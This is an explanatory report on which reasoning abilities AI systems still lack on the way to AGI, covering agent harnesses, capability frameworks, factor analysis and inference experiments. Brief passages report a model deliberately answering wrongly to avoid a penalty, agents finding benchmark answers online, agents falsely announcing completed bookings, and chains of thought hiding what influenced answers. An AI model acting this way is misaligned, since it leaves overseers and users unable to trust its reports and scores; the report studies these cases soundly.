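# Which Reasoning Abilities AI Still Lacks on the Way to Artificial General Intelligence

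## What reasoning is, and what it means for a capability to be missing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who independently coined it in 2001. Definitions differ in which people and tasks they count, so well-informed people can disagree about whether AGI already exists. When releasing its Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or nearly arrived. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models, and Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's systems do. Much of the disagreement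 is about whether AI still lacks some part of reasoning.

Suppose a traveller has booked a week in three cities, with flights, hotels and a timed museum ticket. The airline cancels her second flight, and she asks an AI agent to fix the trip. The agent needs inference, which means drawing a conclusion from premises or evidence, to work out what the cancellation affects. For example, it has to realise without being told that a replacement flight landing in the evening rules out an afternoon at the museum. It needs planning to find a sequence of rebookings that makes the trip work again. It needs consistency so that it doesn't give Thursday as the arrival date in one answer and start the hotel stay on Wednesday in the next. It should also check its own work before reporting success. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that an agent can announce a booking when the airline's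 database holds no reservation.

Programs can already repair disrupted travel plans fairly well. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 500 cases in which one flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. In 125 of them no repair existed, and the right answer was to report that. The best setup got 97% of the cases right. It used a language model to read the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver, a conventional program that searches for a combination meeting every condition, to build the new trip. But its successful repairs changed between six and seven items on average, while a method that used no language model changed one and scored 96.8%. Nobody had told the solver to leave the rest of the trip alone, which a traveller would have assumed it would do.

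*T1-Bench* (2026) records a much worse outcome for GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. A test customer wanted a flight from Washington to Colorado Springs, plus a hotel, some sightseeing and a rental car there. The model assumed that Washington meant the state. It used 21 of its 25 turns searching from Spokane and Tacoma and trying other dates, found nothing, and kept going even after the customer complained that they had said Washington, not Seattle. Then it searched for "Washington", found five flights, booked one, and ran out of turns before it got to the hotel. One bad inference caused the failure, but a system that checked its own work would have doubted that inference after two or three empty results.

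### Models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and it produces an answer by making that prediction over and over. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) stresses that everything such a model does depends on its context, the text it is processing at that moment.

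When a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, those steps, called the chain of thought, join the context and later steps can build on them. At first, users asked for them with phrases like "think step by step". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the effect of writing out steps with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered at once gave "sugar cube", then a strained justification for each line. A model that wrote out its steps tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

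A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to work through such steps before it answers. The training that made these models common uses automatic rewards for correct answers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a maths problem or a programming exercise, and writes 16 attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and assigns a reward r. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the others:

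A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. If four of sixteen attempts are right (r = 1) and twelve are wrong (r = 0), each right attempt gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, ignoring a second reward for correct formatting. If all sixteen are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, at least until it has improved on easier ones.

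DeepSeek did not grade the model's intermediate steps, but its answers still grew longer, and it began to check its results and try alternative approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek used simple rules to assign rewards because models in long training runs learn to exploit rewards assigned by another neural network. The method therefore suits verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check reliably and with little computation.

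Rearranging a trip requires actions as well as text. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools, seeing the result of each action before taking the next. The software around the model that makes this possible is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the language model plus the harness. When the model writes a request for flights on Thursday, the harness runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines what the model sees, where its notes go, how it recovers from a failed step and when it may stop. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update to the harness can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. So people who report that a model failed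 at something have often tested both the model and its harness.

### Does pattern matching count?

This report's working definition of reasoning is drawing valid conclusions from premises or evidence. Burnell and colleagues use nearly the same definition. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) starts with a broader one, the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge, which would cover most of the traveller's problem.

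The dispute is over how a system reaches its conclusion. The web is full of advice to move the hotel booking when the flight changes, and a model that has absorbed enough of it can produce the right answer without deducing it. Burnell and colleagues remark that automatic pattern matching would typically not count as reasoning. Yet they also build their scheme around what a system accomplishes and stay neutral on how it does so. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if only results count, nobody can disqualify a right answer for how the system produced it.

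Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, doubt that the written steps in a model's chain of thought faithfully reflect the computation underneath. The steps may be rationalisations after the fact. Testers can instead set problems unlike anything in the training data, where a memorised pattern ought to fail. This test is also imperfect, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. Still, the further a problem lies from familiar examples, the less well "mere pattern matching" explains a correct solution.

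Song and colleagues leave open whether models reason the way people do, but most claims about missing capabilities can be judged without settling that question. From their reading of about 300 papers, Anand and colleagues conclude that reasoning in language models is a family of behaviours that depend on the task, the tools, the outside memory and how the test is run. If they are right, "can AI reason?" has no single answer, and it makes more sense to ask about each behaviour separately.

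### Four things "missing" can mean

Someone who writes that AI cannot plan, or cannot catch its own errors, may mean that no system has ever done it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, listed things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including independent projects lasting several days and maths and science problems that need novel insight. The entry on mathematics was out of date within the year. A single success refutes this kind of claim, but people can easily keep repeating it afterwards, so it needs to include a date and the name of a system.

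A system may also perform a task, but unreliably. Song and colleagues separate failure from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. Suppose an agent rebooks a trip correctly on 75% of tries. By the arithmetic in Anthropic's guide, it gets all three of three trips right about 42% of the time (0.75³) and at least one right about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Customers will care about the first figure, while the second matters more to a researcher asking whether the ability exists at all.

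An ability may also appear only with the right harness or prompt. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 Flash handled 67% of the cases when it edited the itinerary itself, and 91% when it only had to extract the traveller's requirements and the solver did the rest. The same change lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 88.6% to 84.6%, so adding machinery does not always help. Because the solver did the planning, the 91% may not measure the model's own ability. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, but admit that this is a little like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

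In the last sense, an ability is missing because using it takes too much time or money. An agent that needs six hours to book a flight can book flights, but Burnell and colleagues note that one that takes a minute is likely to be far more useful. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a comparison in which the number of tokens spent per solved task differed up to 40-fold between harnesses, while the share of tasks solved changed little. Many users would not pay forty times the price, so for them the ability might as well not exist. A cheaper harness could solve this problem without any new ability in the model.

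### What a test result can show

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a mind can do, from performance, what it does on one occasion, and van Duijn and colleagues apply this distinction to agents. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because they misunderstood the question, or pass it because they picked up on a cue.

When an agent fails a test, the fault often lies in the test. The airline part of τ-bench, described in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), has an agent handle bookings, cancellations and itinerary changes for a simulated customer while following the airline's written policy. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 13 models on this test, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: answer keys that contradicted the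 policy, ambiguous instructions, and mistakes in the database or the grading. Counting only tasks that an agent solved on all five tries, the average success rate was 20.8% with the flawed tasks and 40.0% without them, which implies a rate below 2% on the flawed tasks. Removing those tasks was bound to raise the average somewhat, because the team began its search among tasks that nearly every agent failed. But the team also checked each task by hand, and failing a task with a wrong answer key is not evidence that an agent lacks an ability.

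Claude Opus 4.5 failed in an odder way on a successor to that test. The policy forbade changes to basic economy tickets, and the graders expected the agent to refuse. But the policy let passengers change cabin class and allowed changes to tickets in the higher classes, so the model upgraded the ticket and then moved the flight, according to Anthropic's own account, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*. In its guide, Anthropic calls this a better solution for the customer, though an airline might disagree. Clearer wording of the policy ended the behaviour. The failing mark is misleading as evidence about planning, because the model had found a two-step route that the graders had not allowed for.

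When a leading model scores zero over many attempts, Anthropic assumes that the task is most often broken. This is good advice for debugging a test, but anyone looking for a missing ability should apply it more carefully, because it could just as easily lead them to dismiss a real gap. A model can also fail deliberately. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote in its chain of thought that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" on physics questions to avoid a penalty.

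A pass can be as misleading as a failure. The same team lists agents that found the answers in blog posts or opened the benchmark's dataset online, and coding agents that read the solution in the project's later history. Graders can also score too generously. The automated judge in *T1-Bench* gave the Washington conversation 4.67 out of 5, even though the trip had no hotel or car.

Even when a model passes a test fairly, its performance may not carry over to another setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same success rate on the airline test, but when customers pushed for a refund or upgrade that the rules didn't allow, GPT-4 Turbo granted it roughly four times as often. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) reports a similar problem with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many researchers treat as a test of general intelligence. Models that scored higher on the puzzles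 were not reliably the ones that users preferred or that did better on everyday language tasks.

By December 2026 the strongest models worked as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. But the same models could still fail at tasks most people find easy.

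## How researchers divide reasoning into parts

For the trip, the traveller's agent needed only inference, planning, consistency and a check on its own work. Measuring how much of general intelligence a system has requires a longer list of abilities and a reason for choosing them. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues published such a list in *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025, and Google DeepMind followed in March 2026 with the framework by Burnell and colleagues. Both teams drew on research on human abilities, but they used different parts of it and disagree about whether planning belongs to reasoning.

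### Where the human list comes from

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, has held across many populations and sets of tests (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Spearman explained it with a single hidden quantity, g, for general intelligence.

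Factor analysis is the method for finding hidden quantities of this kind. The analyst gives many tests to many people, works out how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that would produce those correlations. In the simplest version there is one factor:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + a remainder peculiar to test i

The number λᵢ is the test's loading, which measures how much the test depends on g. If scores are standardised and the model is right, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. For example, if vocabulary and reading comprehension both have a loading of 0.8, they should correlate at 0.64. If they actually correlate at 0.75, the two tests share something besides g, and the analyst adds a second factor, perhaps for verbal ability.

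Psychologists have done this with many sets of tests. The added factors also correlate with one another, so analysing the factors themselves brings back a general factor above them. John Carroll's 1993 survey of such studies arranged the results in three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow skills at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). Carroll's model, combined with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, became the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which nearly all major IQ tests now follow.

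Factor analysis works on differences between people, so an ability that every adult had to the same degree would produce no correlations and no factor. This matters for AI because the theory could leave out abilities that a mind needs. A factor also doesn't have to be a real component of the mind. Krakauer cites an old argument by Godfrey Thomson that g could appear simply because different tests draw on overlapping sets of small mental processes.

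### Ten domains and a score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, made each worth 10 points, and divided those points among narrower skills. A system that scores 100 is AGI. They describe tasks and give examples, and graders use the best tests available at the time to decide whether a system can do them. Because there is no fixed set of questions, a company can't reach 100 by training on one, but two graders may well disagree about whether a system can do a task.

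They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
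| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are more than a year old and predate OpenAI's Astra. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition has scores for only the same two models. The table is therefore evidence about GPT-5 in 2025, and its 57% figure doesn't measure how far AI has progressed by December 2026.

On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems for which habit and learned routines aren't enough. Of its 10 points, 4 are for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or want), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation. Some weights are odd. Planning counts for 1% of the total AGI score, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable.

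The zero for adaptation may also be too low. The example given is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour, is told only "right" or "wrong", and must notice when the rule changes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, on text and image versions of this test, a pattern-completion test and a memory test. The models did best on card sorting, and the top ones matched or beat a group of 11 people on the text versions. The models could see their past moves, which makes the test easier, but people given the same history improved only from 0.78 to 0.84 out of 1. GPT-5 might have earned the missing point on a different version of the card test or at a different setting.

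Long-term memory storage is more plausibly a real gap. The tasks include recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day and applying a format discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 couldn't do this by itself, because its context starts empty with each new conversation. Developers work around this by giving the model very long contexts or letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as memory. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and don't scale to weeks of accumulated experience.

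### What one zero does to the average

The total score is a sum, so ten points for mathematics fully make up for ten missing points for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and note that a system scoring 90% overall with no memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a different way of combining the scores. He used the generalised mean:

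Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is a domain score between 0 and 1, and p controls how much strength in one domain can offset weakness in another. When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean). When p = 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. When p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which lets strong domains offset weak ones even less. For a system with two domains, scored at 90% and 10%, the three means are 50%, 30% and 18%.

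GPT-5's memory score is zero, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so strictly its geometric mean is zero whatever else it can do. Fourati avoided this by replacing every zero with a floor of one millionth. With the scores in the table, the geometric mean is then

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.15

or 15%. Fourati reports 16%, because he starts from a total of 58% instead of 57%.

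Fourati's final measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. As p rises from 0 to 1, GPT-5's mean rises from 15% to 57% and averages about 45%. When p is negative, the very low memory score dominates, and the average is about 1%. The average over the full range is about 23% with the table's scores and 24% in his version. GPT-4 drops from 27% at p = 1 to 7% on the final measure.

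Nearly all of GPT-5's fall from 57% to 24% comes from its zero in memory storage, not from unevenness across all ten domains. The other nine domains have an arithmetic mean of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%. The size of the fall also depends on the floor, and nothing about GPT-5 makes one millionth the right number. With a floor of one thousandth, the geometric mean would be 31% instead of 15%. Fourati also imagines a successor whose only improvement is a memory storage score of 30%. The arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean from 15% to 54%.

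Fourati offers some outside support. On ARC-AGI-2, a later set of the ARC-AGI puzzles, versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18%, nearer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles solved on one hard test is a different quantity from an average over ten domains, and the scores would not have matched if the puzzles had been slightly easier.

He is still right that adding up the scores hides something, because how much a missing ability should lower the total depends on the job. A model can prove a theorem in one sitting without remembering last week, but it needs that memory to manage a traveller's bookings for a year. No single value of p suits both jobs, which is a good reason to follow Hendrycks and colleagues' advice and report the ten scores separately.

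### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues relied less on test scores and also used laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. Their list includes faculties that researchers would be unlikely to identify from IQ tests alone. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Problem solving and social cognition are composites that use several of the others at once.

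Reasoning is narrower here than in the Hendrycks scheme. It covers deduction, induction, analogy, mathematical calculation and abduction (finding the most likely explanation for what one has observed). Planning comes instead under executive functions, the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, which also include suppressing a habitual response and switching between tasks. Metacognition includes judging how likely an answer is to be right, and noticing and correcting errors.

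The framework includes a three-stage testing procedure. Testers first give the system many tasks aimed at each faculty. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, an independent party should check them, and the test questions should stay private so that no model can train on them. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues want adults who represent the population and have finished at least upper secondary school. Finally, the testers calculate the share of those people that the system outperforms in each faculty and draw a profile of the results.

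A system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each one. This is a much stricter standard than matching an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. They are related, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fail. The highest profile the team discusses is the 99th percentile on all ten, which perhaps nobody in the sample would reach.

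Burnell and colleagues used made-up profiles in their paper to show the format, and did not score any real system. Good tests for several faculties didn't exist when they wrote it. At the launch, they announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Two of the abilities the traveller's agent needed, planning and checking its work, are therefore in areas where DeepMind thought measurement was weakest.

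The profile deliberately leaves out speed, although Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of their score. It also leaves out creativity, because people disagree about which new ideas are good, and propensities, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Omitting propensities matters when looking for missing abilities, since an agent that can check a booking but usually doesn't will do well on a test where it is told to check. For a particular job, Burnell and colleagues recommend trying the system on the job itself. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but say that researchers still have to show how weakness in a faculty affects real work.

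The two teams also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, so an agent that keeps good notes in a file could do well on their memory tests. The same agent could still get zero for memory storage from Hendrycks and colleagues.

### One trip, two diagnoses

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate planning with a small travel problem. A traveler has 14 days to visit London for 4 days, Bucharest for 5 and Reykjavik for 7. She must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Direct flights connect London with both other cities, but there are none between Bucharest and Reykjavik.

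The stays add up to 16 days, so each of her two flight days has to count for both cities. London must come in the middle because every flight goes through it. The friend is free only at the end, so Bucharest comes last. That leaves Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

A system might correctly deduce which conditions any proposed itinerary breaks, yet be unable to put together one that meets them all. Under the Hendrycks scheme, the system fails a reasoning task, so part of its reasoning is missing. Under DeepMind's scheme, its reasoning may be perfect, and the fault lies in its executive functions. A headline saying "AI still can't reason" would therefore be defensible under the first scheme but wrong under the second.

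This happens with real scores too. One of the three reasoning points that GPT-5 lost was for adapting to a changed rule, and DeepMind would count that as cognitive flexibility, an executive function. The main differences for the abilities discussed in this report are these:

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction and induction | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning |
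| Planning | On-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions |
| Adapting to a changed rule | On-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions |
| Theory of mind | On-the-spot reasoning | Social cognition |
| Working memory | A domain of its own | Executive functions |
| Noticing one's own errors | No separate entry | Metacognition |
| Giving the same answer twice | No separate entry | No separate entry |

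The last two rows are the hardest to classify. Suppose the system returns an itinerary with a flight from Bucharest to Reykjavik and wrongly announces that it meets every condition. DeepMind's scheme has a name for the false announcement, but Hendrycks and colleagues can record it only as a failed planning item. Neither list has a category for a system that solves the problem on Monday and fails it on Tuesday. Burnell and colleagues mention that repeated runs can give wildly different results, but they treat this as a source of uncertainty in the measurements, whereas for someone who depends on the itinerary it is a defect in the system.

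### Lists that start from AI

Song and colleagues draw more directly on AI models, classifying their reasoning failures in two ways. The first is by the kind of reasoning involved, which can be informal (everyday judgement), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (dealing with physical surroundings). The second is by the kind of failure. Fundamental failures arise from how the models work, others are confined to one area of application, and robustness failures occur when a model answers a question correctly but gets a slightly reworded version wrong. Unlike the earlier schemes, this one covers inconsistent answers. Its weakness is that much of the evidence comes from GPT-4 and other models that have long been superseded, so a failure that looked fundamental in 2023 may since have disappeared.

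In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) attribute agents' difficulty working alone over long periods to five gaps: keeping track of a situation over time, pursuing goals, self-monitoring, interacting with an environment, and learning from experience. None is called reasoning, but the first comes close because it includes revising a belief when new evidence contradicts it. Many models did this unreliably in the research they reviewed. The paper is a literature review with no new tests, so it is better evidence of which problems researchers report than of how common each one is.

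The largest of these lists, in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026), has 14 domains and 91 subskills, again taken from the study of people and arranged in three layers. Perception, attention and memory form the bottom layer, reasoning is in the middle, and planning and metacognition are at the top because in people they develop later and build on the rest. The team then had three language models label 15,934 AI papers from 2023 to 2025 by the abilities each paper studied, with a fourth model settling difficult cases. Reasoning was a direct subject of 21.3% of the papers, planning of 13.5% and metacognition of 3.0%. The short list of known failures in metacognition may partly reflect how few people have studied it.

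Fang and colleagues also describe "ability inversion," in which models solve advanced problems but make mistakes in counting or simple symbol manipulation. This is hard to reconcile with their division of reasoning into layers. If planning depended on basic operations in a machine as it does in a child, a model that miscounts shouldn't be able to plan well. They say they have not tested whether the layers depend on each other in this way.

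### Do the parts come apart in machines?

Researchers can use the method that produced the human list on AI too, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues did this in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), three years before the DeepMind framework, using 29 models from the GPT-3 era and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting raw text) and reasoning.

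The reasoning factor is weak evidence that reasoning can be measured separately. The team admitted that the statistical fit was poor, and the factor seems to reflect more than the ability to draw conclusions. Two tasks designed to test deduction had loadings of only 0.40 and 0.28 on it, while a task about spotting toxic comments had a loading of 0.83.

Later studies with more models mostly found a single dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and found that one factor explained about 66% of the variation in scores. They also needed a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In people, the general factor typically explains 40% to 60%, so by this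 standard machine abilities are more strongly correlated with each other than human ones are.

One explanation for much of this is that each new model is an attempt to improve on the last, whereas people who take an IQ test are roughly a sample of a population. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, which alone makes scores rise together. The models have also learned from much the same text. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, measured the effect of time on a leaderboard from July 2026. His main analysis used the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When he removed the effect of date from every score, the factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so a large general factor remained.

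Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. If models differed only in general ability, a single number per model would predict those scores as well as several. Three factors gave somewhat better predictions than a single number with the simple linear methods that worked best overall, but the single number did better with methods based on decision trees. The standard rules for counting factors had also given just one. So the benchmarks probably contain some information about separate abilities, but not enough to divide them cleanly.

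Krakauer thinks the general factor has been weakening. On four older benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on, after reasoning models arrived. A second factor seemed to separate models that search deeply from models that recall widely. This would be an important result if it held up, because it would mean that training for reasoning had separated one ability from the others. But the last period contains only four models, and some of the benchmarks were close to their ceiling by then. When all models score near the maximum, small chance differences determine their ranking, and correlations shrink.

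Even a perfect general factor wouldn't rule out a missing ability, because factor analysis only compares models with one another. If every model scored zero on a test of long-term memory storage, the scores wouldn't vary, and the analysis would have to leave the test out. Finding an ability that all models lack requires comparing them with a fixed standard.

### Do human categories fit AI?

*On the Measure of a Model* raises the more basic objection that psychologists and neuroscientists have never agreed on what intelligence is, so AI researchers who adopt the concept inherit the confusion. Burnell and colleagues accept part of this. They think some human abilities are probably irrelevant to AI and that AI will probably develop others that people lack. Language models already take in text directly as tokens, without seeing or hearing it, which people cannot do.

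The memory test that Haznitrama and colleagues used shows how a category of human ability can fit AI models badly. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. People given a record of their moves scored nearly full marks, so the hard part for them was remembering. The models always had the complete record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures. Most of GPT-5's trouble was therefore in using information from images, although a psychologist would report a low score on this test as poor working memory.

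Human categories still make a natural standard for AGI, which by definition is about matching what people can do, whatever goes on inside the machine. Using them to explain or repair a failure is riskier, because it assumes that "planning" or "working memory" is a separate part that developers could fix. The 2023 factor analysis has one hint that abilities can change separately. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on predicting raw text (−0.50). But the 29 models in the analysis also differed in many other ways. A better test would be to train one model on planning alone and check which of its other scores changed.

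## Inference: drawing conclusions from what is known

Deduction and induction count as reasoning in both schemes, but researchers usually distinguish at least five kinds of inference, and the traveller's cancelled flight can supply an example of each:

| Kind of inference | Example | What would make the conclusion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction: the conclusion must be true if the premises are | The museum closes at five and the new flight lands at seven, so she can't visit that day | A false premise (the museum stays open late on Thursdays) or an invalid step |
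| Induction: generalising from cases | The airline cancelled this flight on the last three Fridays, so it will probably cancel it next Friday | Too few cases, or cases unlike the next one (a strike caused all three and is over) |
| Abduction: inferring the best explanation | The hotel can't find her booking, so the travel site probably never sent it | A better explanation that nobody considered, such as a misspelt surname |
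| Analogy: carrying a conclusion over from a similar case | Another hotel in the chain refunded a missed night, so this one will too | A difference that matters, such as an owner with different refund rules |
| Causal inference: working out what an action would change | Travellers with insurance miss fewer connections, so buying insurance would help her catch hers | A common cause: cautious people buy insurance and also leave more time between flights |

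A valid deduction from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. The other kinds of inference can, so someone can generalise sensibly from every flight on record and still be wrong about the next one. They are also harder to teach to a machine with DeepSeek's method of automatic rewards, because a program can check a deduction but often has nothing to check an explanation against.

### Right answers and good reasons

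A correct answer can come from invalid steps. A child who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method would turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. The validity of each step therefore has to be checked separately from the answer. With language models, it also has to be checked whether the written steps produced the answer at all.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' chains of thought disclose what influenced their answers. They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models date from early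 2025, but the result is a good reason not to treat a convincing chain of thought as a record of how a model reached its answer.

Most benchmarks grade only the final answer, so a model can score well even when its reasoning steps are wrong or don't affect the answer. The people who argued in 2023 and 2024 that language models only match patterns were raising this problem, and they designed experiments to expose it.

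### The experiments behind "only pattern matching"

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 correctly named celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but when given the parents, it correctly named the famous child 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The team also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, to rule out any influence from older training data. After training on sentences that put a description before a name, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of the names.

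The training objective explains much of this. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, written P(B | A), but nothing in the objective directly raises P(A | B), which the model needs to answer the reverse question.

But the same models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) confirmed this contrast with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They also found that training worked better when they first had a model write out inferences from the facts and added these to the training text. So the curse is a fault in how models store and retrieve facts, and it shows little about whether they can draw a simple conclusion from a premise in the prompt. Mary Lee Pfeiffer is no longer a useful test case, because the paper on the curse made her famous.

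In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains of inference using multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but almost never succeeded with four-digit numbers. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had been trained on but failed almost completely at larger ones, although the method is the same. They concluded that the models had matched fragments of calculations seen in training instead of learning the procedure.

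They also argued that errors must accumulate. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake spoils the result, then

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of 100 steps is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. These figures assume that the model never notices a mistake. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model tries again, 1,000 correct steps take about 1,010 attempts (1,000 / 0.99).

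Reasoning models could soon multiply longer numbers. Yuntian Deng of the University of Waterloo reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's o1 did fairly well with numbers of up to nine digits each, and in February 2025 that o3-mini began to struggle only past thirteen digits each. A model with a calculator or a few lines of code can handle all of these sizes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that people were mocking the leading models for their multiplication only a few years before those models began solving open problems.

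For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple tested whether models rely on memorised questions. They turned 100 school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Changing the buyer's name in a problem about apples shouldn't affect someone who understands the problem, but most models' scores dropped by a few points and varied from one version to the next.

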